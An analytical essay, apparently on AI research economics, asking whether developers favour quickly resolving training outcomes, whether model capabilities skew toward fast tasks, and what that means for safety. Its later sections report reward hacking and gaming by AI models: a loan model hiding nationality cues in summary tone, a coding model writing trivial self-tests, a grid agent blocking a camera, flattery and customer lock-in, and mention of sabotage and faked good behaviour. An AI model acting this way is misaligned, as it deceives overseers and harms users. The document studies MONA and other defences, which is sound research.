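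Companies may have been less patient than public funders for two reasons, and the study doesn't show which matters more. They may put too little weight on future profits in general. Patents also favour short trials, because a US patent lasts 20 years from filing and companies usually file soon after discovering a drug. If the trial starts at filing, a 3-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales and an 18-year trial leaves two.

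Applied Clinical Trials' *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* criticises the registry behind the counts as a biased subset of all cancer trials. That makes the totals less reliable, but it would explain the main result only if the registry missed long private trials more often than short ones, and did so only for cancers without accepted early endpoints.

#### How far the comparison goes

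Like a drug patent, an AI model's lead starts to run out before the slow outcome is known. In the cancer study, companies also did more research where an accepted early signal existed, so a trusted early measure of, say, whether business advice works could draw AI developers towards that problem. Such a measure takes time to establish. According to *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, researchers have to run many trials before they can validate a surrogate endpoint. A developer might leave this expensive work to its rivals if every developer would be free to use the result.

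A drug company usually can't sell a drug until its trial is over, but an AI developer can sell a model first and collect outcomes from paying customers. Waiting for those outcomes delays only the AI developer's next improvement, so it should discourage AI developers less than drug companies. But an AI developer has usually replaced the model by the time the outcomes arrive, while a drug is still the same product at the end of its trial. AI developers also lack the years of legal protection that drug companies get, so a competitor could overtake them within weeks.

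There also aren't many publicly funded AI training runs to compare with those of companies. So even if companies clearly avoided slow outcomes, it would be hard to tell whether they avoided them more than is good for society.

### Reasons to wait

Developers last much longer than their models. OpenAI's o1-mini lost first place on Epoch AI's index to the company's own o1, so the two models together kept OpenAI in the lead for 194 days. Customers can also move between models from the same developer. When nine in ten teams using Claude Fable 5 on Vercel's service cut back in August 2026, more of them switched to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. If Anthropic could apply what it had learned from Fable 5 to Opus 5, it would still have benefited from many of the same customers.

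But Clubic reports that six in ten of the teams that changed models also changed developers. Anthropic received at least 61 per cent of spending on the service every month from December to August, but only about 32 per cent in the November report. If a developer waits a year to help its current customers, many of them may have left by then.

Slow data are also hard for rivals to copy, because renting more computers doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes. If one developer starts recording one-year outcomes in January and another starts in July, the second stays six months behind unless it can buy older records. The formula leaves this out, although an advantage that rivals can't match for a year may be worth more than a quick improvement that they copy within weeks.

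The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) doubts that data can give a developer a lasting advantage. He argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that earlier supposed advantages, such as data from chatbot users, have done little to reduce competition. He suspects that staff moving between companies, rumours or reverse engineering have cancelled them out. Rivals do catch up quickly in general ability. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Most of the data developers have competed with so far came quickly, though, so records of one-year outcomes might still give a longer-lasting advantage. However, a rival might be able to train on the answers of a model that had learned from those outcomes, without seeing the outcomes. Sheng and colleagues' experiments with stored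 answers suggest that this could work for some skills.

Customers may also demand better long-run results as models become more alike. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found four companies within 25 points of one another in March 2026 on a leaderboard where people vote between pairs of answers. Anthropic and OpenAI were 22 points apart, which means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 53 per cent of the time. The report concludes that competition is shifting towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields. In TechRadar's *What AI usage is really telling us about enterprise adoption*, Vercel's chief technology officer argues that customers should judge AI by what it achieves rather than what it costs, though his company profits when they use more of it.

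Reliability and business results both take time to observe. A customer that changes models every six weeks never sees what one model would have done for it over a year. It can reward a developer for slow results only by judging the developer's record across several models, or by signing a contract that ties part of the price to the later outcome. Such a contract would give the developer a direct financial reason to wait.

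### What laboratories buy and build

If competition pushes AI companies towards quick outcomes, their spending on training tasks should reflect it. Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic scoring. His examples teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who estimates that billions of dollars go to experts, such as doctors and scientists, who write questions and example answers.

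All of these tasks can give a reward long before the real outcome is known. A checker can confirm today that a spreadsheet calculates next year's profit correctly from its assumptions, but not that the business will earn that profit. An expert can write a model answer showing what they would do before anyone knows whether it would work.

This is weak evidence about competition. Patel and Millidge are commentators, and the leading laboratories don't seem to publish what share of their training tasks have slow outcomes. A company without rivals might also prefer tasks it can score in seconds, because they are cheaper and allow more corrections. Some suppliers offer slower outcomes in a form developers can use quickly. Lightning Rod Labs turns clients' old records into training data, and Oro AI simulates a business quarter, but their existence doesn't show how much the leading laboratories buy.

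### The pace of releases is a choice

Developers can slow down when they have a strong enough reason. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that it again paused training of its latest models in late September. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI made these decisions because of safety concerns, so they don't show that it would slow down to wait for better training data.

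Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra lowered the delay-to-release ratio without changing the delay itself. If the model had come out halfway between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the ratio for a 90-day business quarter would have been 2.4 instead of 1.2.

Whether slower releases make late results more valuable depends on what rivals do. If all leading developers released half as often and the half-life of a lead doubled to 98 days, a 90-day result would keep 53 per cent of its value instead of 28 per cent, even with no carry-over. A developer that slowed down alone could receive the result while its model was still its newest, but rivals would overtake that model as quickly as before.

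## Are capabilities skewed toward tasks that resolve quickly?

Even if competition pushes developers towards quick results, their models may still improve at tasks that take longer to resolve. A model that learns to reason carefully from mathematics problems might also reason better about next year's sales. According to the skew hypothesis, this benefit is only partial, so among tasks that are equally difficult and equally easy to score, models improve less on the ones whose outcomes come later.

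The hypothesis concerns improvement, not how well models do today. People also find next year's inflation harder to predict than next month's, so a model's lower score on the longer forecast is no sign of a skew. Let F₁ and F₂ be an older and a newer model's scores on tasks with fast outcomes, and S₁ and S₂ their scores on tasks with slow outcomes that people find just as hard. The skew is then

D = (F₂ − F₁) − (S₂ − S₁)

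If the fast score rises from 50 to 70 per cent and the slow score from 50 to 60, D is 10 points. If D is zero or negative on well-matched tasks, the hypothesis is wrong.

### Where the prediction comes from

An early version of the idea concerned the cost of training. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computing it would take to train a model that could transform the economy. Her formula is

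C = c · H · K · P^α

Here c is the compute a model uses per second when it runs at human speed, and H is the "effective horizon length", measured in those seconds. K · P^α is the number of horizons of experience that a model with P parameters needs. Epoch AI explains the effective horizon length as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to a model made it better or worse. A second's worth may be enough for predicting the next word, while running a company could require years' worth.

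The cost rises in proportion to H. Cotra estimated that training a small model to learn new video games as quickly as a person would cost about $200 million, assuming a one-hour horizon. With a 90-day horizon, the same formula gives $432 billion, 2,160 times as much. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible for a model that could transform the economy, and called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

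But H measures how long a model runs, not how long the outcome takes to arrive. A 90-day horizon takes a lot of computing because the model has to work through 90 days of experience for each result. If a model proposes a drug in ten minutes and a trial reports three years later, the wait uses no computing. Cotra mentions calendar time mainly to point out that a model with a horizon of years would have to run much faster than a person, or its training would take too long. Her formula therefore predicts slow progress on long tasks, and is only indirectly relevant to late outcomes.

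The formula that estimates training cost from a task's horizon length may not work well even for long tasks. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an analysis by a researcher at Epoch AI, notes that running a company could have a horizon up to 100 million times as long as balancing a pole on your hand. But a developer can do most of the training on short tasks and only a little on long ones, so the formula would greatly overestimate the cost of training a model to run a company. The analysis found that the theoretical evidence weakly supports the formula and the experimental evidence is inconclusive.

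In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He argued that training works best if people can check a solution within seconds, agree on what a good solution is, can check many at once, can trust the check, and can rank solutions by quality. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at tasks that meet these conditions.

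Wei's example of a slow task is a new diet, which takes a moment to propose but years to test. The diet also fails several of the other conditions, because a trial needs many people and their health depends on much besides what they eat. So even if AI is bad at inventing diets, the delay may not be the reason. Wei also notes that preparation can make a task quicker to check, as an answer key does for a mathematics problem. An archive of past events does the same for forecasts.

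### Can skills transfer from fast tasks?

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 exchange in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disagreed about how far practice on fast tasks can replace experience of slow ones. Narayanan argued that AI often has to learn by doing real work inside organisations. He said this limits the speed of progress because developers have to wait for the data and because people are reluctant to have a system tested on them while it still makes mistakes.

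Cotra replied that skills might transfer from games, code and simulations, where data are easy to collect. For example, after ten million attempts at video games, a model might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. Such transfer would greatly reduce the number of slow results a developer needs, but not the time each one takes, so it would help most if the model needed few rounds of correction.

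They largely agreed on what evidence would matter. Narayanan said he would be convinced if someone developed, entirely or mostly in a laboratory, a real-world skill such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. He would also change his views substantially if a general personal assistant that could book flights and send emails worked well out of the box within a year or two.

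Neither test isolates outcome delay, since a flight booking works or fails within minutes. Narayanan stressed a different obstacle, the harm done by errors. He found research tools more useful than shopping agents because a bad paragraph in a report does less harm than a wrong purchase. Fear of harmful mistakes can keep people from letting a model practise a task, even when they would know the result at once.

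### Evidence for a skew

Models have improved fast on some tasks that a computer can check, such as the research-level mathematics problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI corrected the test in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and the Tier 4 set shrank from 50 problems to 43. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the early score on the rest would have been only about 9 per cent.

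Tasks that resolve slowly have no comparable record. Wei notes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years met his first four conditions, including quick checking, and that benchmarks that didn't would have struggled to become popular. If a benchmark took a year to score a model, the developer would often have replaced that model several times before the score arrived. Fast progress on benchmarks therefore shows that AI can improve quickly when checking is quick, but we can't infer from it that slow checking makes improvement slow.

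Simulated businesses partly fill this gap. In one such simulation, SMB Bench, only three of 16 leading models made more money than a fixed buying rule. But this result covers only current models, so it doesn't show how much models have improved.

#### From code to finished software

Software lets us compare quick and late results within the same field. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

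| Measure | Level relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps generally increased, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. The gains shrink as the measures move from code, which a programmer can test at once, to public use, which takes months to observe.

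This is what a skew would look like, but Demirer and colleagues explain it by human bottlenecks. People still have to review code, decide what to release and find users for it. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model with one AI stage, one human stage and equal weights, output is

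Y = (½ · A⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the AI stage's output and H is now human effort, both starting at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises by only 24 per cent. Even with unlimited code, it would rise by only 26 per cent. Human bottlenecks can therefore account for most of the drop from commits to releases, even if the AI tools are just as good at the slow parts of the work.

The marketplace results are also hard to interpret. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have discovered them yet. And someone who uses a new app often spends less time on others, so total use might not rise even if apps got better.

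### Forecasting has improved although its outcomes are slow

Forecasting is the best evidence against a strong skew. Models have become much better at answering questions about events a month away, even though these take about 250,000 times as long to resolve as a ten-second unit test.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026, the gap had nearly closed, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one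 measured would arise by chance 41 per cent of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

AI systems have also done well in open contests. In February 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, cautions that such contests are closer to exhibition matches than strict comparisons.

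#### Weaknesses in the comparison

ForecastBench's human scores come from a single round in 2024, as Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* stresses. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute.

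Some of the AI scores also depend on other people's forecasts. About half of each overall score comes from questions on prediction platforms, where a model can repeat the current market price. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the entrants with enough resolved market questions and found that 442 did worse than the price they had received. None, including the superforecasters, clearly did better after allowing for the number of entrants tested.

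The more serious problem for the skew hypothesis is that ForecastBench's questions look ahead by anything from a week to ten years, but those resolved so far are mostly the shortest-range ones, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The results therefore show that models have improved at forecasts over weeks and perhaps months, but not yet whether they have improved as much at forecasts over several years.

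The results also don't show that models learned from slow outcomes. Many leading systems combine general models with research tools, and developers can rerun the systems on snapshots of old data to see which instructions would have worked best. General models are only about six months behind the specialised systems, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. That fits Cotra's argument about transfer, since a model can improve at forecasting by getting better at reasoning and research.

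#### Forecasts and decisions

Decisions require conditional forecasts, which differ from ordinary forecasts of elections and interest rates. A company thinking of raising its prices, for example, needs to forecast how many customers it would lose if it did. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

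This gap may have little to do with delay. Conditional questions can resolve as quickly as ordinary ones, but nobody observes what would have happened under the other choice. Experts told Astral Codex Ten that they expected gradual improvement, and they were preparing a better test.

### Why longer tasks haven't slowed progress

METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This growth surprised people who had expected training to be less efficient on longer tasks.

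In 2026, Patel's *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* offered $20,000 for short essays on several open questions, including this one. He gave two reasons why progress might have slowed. First, if an agent has to work for days before anyone can score it, developers get less feedback for the same amount of computing. A million tokens produces 100 rewards when each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, but only one when an attempt takes the full million. Second, developers had greatly increased the computing they used for reinforcement learning between GPT-4 and o3, and couldn't soon repeat an increase of that size. Patel asked what this argument had missed.

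In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke suggests that developers may have learned to use their computers far more efficiently, mostly by fixing mistakes. He repeats a story that the first GPT-4 training run added up many small numbers in a format that was too imprecise. If bugs like that waste most of a training run, fixing them could save more computing than longer tasks add. He offers no measurements, and the story is second-hand.

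Goedecke also doubts that we can tell how fast models are improving, because people can easily see when a model is less intelligent than they are but struggle to judge one that is about as intelligent or more so. This is a good reason to distrust people's impressions, but a weaker objection to METR's figures, which count completed tasks.

Goedecke's last explanation, the most useful one here, is that a model may fail at a long task because it gives up, forgets what it was doing or handles its tools badly, rather than because it can't reason well enough. In one experiment, researchers asked models to solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed hundreds of moves. Goedecke says the failures came from models that refused to start once they recognized how many steps there were, although they could carry out any smaller part of the solution. A model that learns to persist on two-hour tasks may also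 persist on ten-hour ones.

Cotra had anticipated much of this in 2020, when she listed ways in which training might need shorter horizons than the task itself:

- People can reward behaviour that they expect to work out well later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth.
- A model can learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into long plans.
- A strategy learned on short versions of a problem may also work on long ones, as the rules of addition do for longer numbers.
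- The part of a skill that takes a long time to learn from may be simple, so that a few long examples are enough.

Cotra illustrates the last of these with a game in which an agent has to learn how to walk and whether to go left or right. Walking is complicated but gives feedback at every step, while the correct direction becomes clear only after 10,000 steps. If 999 of every 1,000 examples concern walking, the average horizon is (999 × 1 + 1 × 10,000) / 1,000, or about 11 steps. She also mentions OpenAI's program for the video game Dota, which had a horizon of about two minutes in games that last about 20. It still played at a high level because its excellent short-term tactics made up for mediocre long-term strategy.

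More computing also helped. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later finding that Cotra had underestimated how fast effective computing, which combines spending, chip prices and better methods, would grow each year. Developers could therefore run longer attempts than she had expected.

None of these answers has strong experimental support, and most developers don't publish enough about their training for anyone to test them. Cotra's list seems the most convincing because developers are known to use several of the methods on it, including early signals and training on short tasks first. But the Dota example shows that a model can do well overall while its long-term strategy remains weak. Users will notice this weakness only when good tactics are no longer enough.

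### Delay and its companions

Patel's puzzle is about how much computing each reward takes, which depends on task length, while the skew hypothesis is about the wait for an outcome after the work is done. Tasks with long outcome delays tend to differ from coding and mathematics in several other ways, any of which could slow improvement. The entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Task | Outcome delay | Task length | Scoring | Records of the work | Role of chance |
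|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a program | Seconds | An hour | Clear | Plentiful | Small |
| Write a formal proof | Under a minute | A month | Clear | Few | None |
| Write a moving story | An hour | Days | Vague | Plentiful | Small |
| Win a new board game | An hour | An hour | Clear | Few | Medium |
| Forecast next year's inflation | Over a year | 20 minutes | Clear | Plentiful | Large |
| Run a company | Years | Years | Vague | Few | Large |

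People often compare tasks like the first and the last, which differ in every column. If models are good at repairing programs and bad at running companies, we can't tell which of these differences is responsible.

Scoring can be vague even when outcomes resolve quickly. Tom Reed, a writer on AI policy, notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. Delay doesn't explain this gap, because a maintainer can usually judge a repair the same day. The gap exists because automatic tests don't measure some of what maintainers care about.

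*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that models are good at coding partly because the text they learn from is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but few records of people doing the work step by step. Reed's example is the card game Dominion, which Claude can write about well but isn't great at playing, even though a game ends quickly and has a clear winner. He concludes that developers will need to deploy models throughout the economy to collect the missing data. If he is right, models would be weak even at many tasks that resolve quickly until developers had collected records of them.

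Chance can hide the effect of a good decision even when the result arrives at once. Suppose 1.0 per cent of people click on one advertisement and 1.1 per cent on another. An advertiser would have to show each to a separate group of about 83,000 people before the difference was twice its standard error. A busy website can do that in a day. A company with 1,000 new customers a year would need about 166 years, and waiting a year for each result would add only one year to the total.

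Some outcomes may be so unpredictable that no amount of training helps. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for sports and 6 per cent for films' box-office earnings. If those models were close to the limit, forecasters would soon stop improving no matter how quickly they got feedback. The post disputes this reading and gives a probability of about 70 per cent that AI will go far beyond the best humans. Because luck usually matters more over longer periods, a fair test of whether capabilities are skewed toward quick tasks needs to compare models with the best achievable score at each delay. Even superforecasters do worse on distant events. In a 2015 study cited by the Hindustan Times, they did as well on events 300 days away as ordinary forecasters did on events 60 days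 away.

The tasks behind METR's time horizons vary in length but hardly vary in how long their outcomes take to resolve. A program can score most of them as soon as the model finishes, whether the work would take a person ten minutes or ten hours. The tasks therefore can't be used to measure how delay affects performance. A model with a 12-hour time horizon might be excellent or terrible at decisions whose results arrive after 90 days.

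Estimates of time horizons are also imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

### A test that could isolate delay

A fair test needs pairs of tasks that differ only in when their outcomes arrive. Companies' records of past randomised experiments could provide them. Suppose the company with 1,000 new customers a day has often sent two versions of a welcome email to random halves of its customers. For each experiment, it knows which version got more people to finish setting up their accounts on the first day, and which kept more subscribers after 90 days.

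A researcher could show a model both emails from a past experiment and ask which one led to more first-day setups or, for other experiments, higher 90-day retention. The two questions take equally long to answer, can be scored just as clearly, and involve the same kind of text. The researcher would use only experiments with a clear winner, to limit the effect of chance, and would match the two sets for difficulty by choosing ones on which human experts are right equally often. The records would have to be private, because a model might otherwise have already read the results.

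Because all the outcomes are in the archive, the test wouldn't take 90 days. The researcher could run it on several generations of models in one week, including open-weight models that no developer can withdraw. Made-up scores for two of them might look like this:

| Question | Older model | Newer model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which email won on the first day? | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
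| Which email won after 90 days? | 60% | 65% | 5 points |

The skew D is 10 points here. If the answers are independent, the researcher would need about 360 experiments of each kind for D to be twice its standard error, and about four times as many to detect a skew of 5 points. A large online company could have that many on file, but a hospital or a small wholesaler wouldn't. Following four or five model generations would help separate a lasting trend from one unusual model.

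This design tests only judgement, and a model that can predict which of two emails works better might still write bad ones. Testing the models' writing would require sending their own emails to customers and waiting 90 days for each round, although one round could include several model generations.

A positive result would also leave the cause uncertain. Models might be better at predicting first-day results because developers reward them for quick outcomes, or because people write more about clicks and sign-ups than about retention. To find out, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same rewards, but delay one copy's rewards by a fixed time. Zheng and colleagues did something similar when they trained on answers that were 256 updates old, but only on mathematics and within a single training run. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* also suggests training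 on one task with rewards that cover different periods, but its author had not run that experiment.

Nobody seems to have published a test that matches tasks in this way and follows them over several model generations. The closest results come from Ye and colleagues, who asked a model about the same events on different dates. Training helped most with the forecasts made furthest ahead of the events, the opposite of what a simple skew toward quickly resolved tasks would produce. But those forecasts had more room for improvement, and every outcome was already in the archive when training began.

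ForecastBench could provide a partial test as more of its questions resolve. It generates many of them from fixed templates and public data, so researchers could compare forecasts of the same interest rate a week ahead and a year ahead, and measure each against a simple statistical forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would add a more recent human comparison. The year-ahead questions from that round won't resolve until autumn 2027, and the ten-year questions won't resolve until 2036.

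## What a preference for quick outcomes would mean for safety

Training on quick outcomes affects how models go about their work, even if it doesn't skew what they can do. Some researchers expect it to be safer, because a model that is never rewarded for distant consequences is less likely to learn long plans that its overseers don't understand. Others expect it to be more dangerous, because it rewards actions that look good at first, even if they cause harm later.

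Suppose the company with 1,000 new customers a day trains a model to look after them. The model can help them honestly, flatter them, or get them to store their files in a format that no rival's product can open, which makes leaving expensive. The figures in the table are made up.

| Behaviour | Customers pleased on the first day | Still subscribed after 90 days | Good for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
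| Honest help | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| Flattery | 80% | 50% | No |
| Locking customers in | 60% | 75% | No |

The model learns to flatter customers if the company rewards first-day satisfaction, and to lock them in if it rewards retention after 90 days. Both groups of researchers can therefore be right, and neither reward favours honest help.

### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method meant to prevent plans like the lock-in, even if nobody recognises them. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. MONA trains the model to maximise only

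r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the reward that arrives right after action a in situation s, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must judge the action without seeing its results. In the example, moving a customer's files into a closed format would earn approval only if the overseer thought it was a good idea. The extra retention 90 days later would add nothing to the reward.

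MONA removes the incentive only for reward hacks that take several steps, so a single flattering reply can still win approval. A model could also stumble on a harmful plan. Farquhar and colleagues cite the researcher Richard Ngo, who warned that a model might learn to plan for itself while it works, even if its training is short-sighted.

### An experiment with loan decisions

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which decided on invented loan applications in two steps. It first had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a second model penalised it if it did. It then accepted or rejected the application based only on its own summary, and received a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one.

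The researchers designed the data so that an applicant's finances indicated the "correct" decision 70 per cent of the time, while nationality always did, because Welsh applicants were always to be accepted and English ones rejected. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, compared with 1 for a model that used it.

With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the penalty. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively, and to read the tone of the summary when it made the decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's reward fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. It had received the same rewards, but the reward for the decision didn't count towards the summary.

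The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the hidden signals. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but ordinary training led it to use tone instead. They suspect that the model's earlier safety training had taught it to avoid the subject.

#### What the method gives up

In the loan task, MONA training lowered the reward by as much as 0.6 per decision, but all of the lost reward would have come from using nationality. In a programming experiment, the model wrote ten tests for its own code and earned a reward for passing them. After ordinary training, it wrote the same trivial test ten times, along with code that passed the test but didn't solve the problem. After MONA training, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests the researchers had kept back.

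The method sacrifices more performance when a good plan looks bad to the overseer. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that top players first thought was a blunder. A model trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for models whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for today's systems, whose mistakes they consider limited and mostly detectable.

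#### A follow-up with an imperfect overseer

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines another of the original experiments, a small grid game in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, so the agent can get more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes.

| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
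|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from the original researchers' published data, so they aren't an independent replication. In the third row, two simple statistical models supplied the approval. The agent didn't cheat, but it also rarely did the task. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The approval also relied on a model trained to recognise cheating, whereas MONA is meant to work when the overseer can't recognise it. The results from this game therefore don't yet show whether MONA works with a realistic overseer.

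### A short delay is not a short plan

MONA limits how many steps share a reward, regardless of how much time passes between them, so quick outcomes alone don't give the same protection. In the loan experiment, the decision followed the summary almost at once, and ordinary training still produced a hidden plan that linked the two. A programming agent that works for hours and gets its test results a few seconds later has a very short outcome delay, but its reward covers thousands of steps.

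A preference for quick outcomes therefore discourages only plans that pay off after scoring. It would stop a company from rewarding the lock-in directly, but a surrogate index could bring the incentive back, because early signals chosen using late outcomes carry over the flaws of those outcomes. If old records show that customers with files in the closed format stay longer, the index will reward the model for converting files on the first day.

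### Getting what people can measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argued in *What failure looks like* that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". As *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises the reasoning, easily measured goals have always been easier to pursue than others, but machine learning widens the gap, so society could keep pursuing them well after they stop matching what people want.

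One reason a goal can be hard to measure is that its results take too long to appear. A government could find out within a week whether an AI system's explanation of a pension reform reassures voters, but would need decades to find out whether the reform left them better off. An AI system trained on the quick result would get better at reassuring people, whether or not the reform was good.

The critique expresses doubt that this is likely enough to worry about, but doesn't call any of the objections decisive. Companies and governments already chase misleading figures, and they sometimes notice and change course. Christiano's argument therefore depends on whether people's ability to raise the figures improves faster with AI than their ability to check what the figures mean.

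Small experiments support the first half of the argument. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model was trained to score well on a reward model that imitates people's preferences. Its score kept rising, but its results on a separate benchmark, MindEval, improved and then declined. The same happened when the training covered whole conversations with simulated users. The model had learned tricks such as asking several questions at once. When the researchers added penalties for such tricks, the benchmark results stayed high.

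They could correct the model because they had a second measure during training. OpenAI could likewise withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days because the flattery was obvious. If a decline shows up only in slow outcomes, it could go unnoticed for years.

### When one remedy worsens the other problem

In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, feedback after a simulated outcome made the assistant more honest. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the same approach can encourage hidden plans, and tested this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the resulting decision as the approval, instead of asking an overseer to judge the summary. The model again learned to signal nationality through tone.

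Simulated businesses are more like the loan task than the shopping task, because an agent's early actions affect everything that follows. The loan model could likewise influence the later decision, but the shopping assistant couldn't change a product's features. A developer who bases approval on how the agent's own simulated quarter turns out loses most of MONA's protection, although the agent still can't learn tricks that work only outside the simulator.

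A developer could instead keep late outcomes out of the reward and use them to check the reviewers. If steps that the reviewers approved in January turned out badly by April, the developer could train the reviewers better. This would put less pressure on the model to find hidden plans than rewarding it for the April results, but the reviewers would improve only as fast as the outcomes arrived.

Each of the two dangers may also make the other worse. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), models that learn to exploit rewards in training may go on to worse behaviour, such as sabotage or faking good behaviour to get through training. A model that learned only quick tricks could then develop dangerous behaviour that nobody had rewarded.

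### Safety work with slow or missing feedback

If AI improves fastest where results come quickly, it may help least with the safety work that has the slowest feedback. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers using AI for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. He is most optimistic about automating the parts that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. The MONA experiments are an example, because the researchers could measure cheating as soon as training ended. Carlsmith hopes that a large amount of this work would help people safely automate the rest, which he calls conceptual alignment research.

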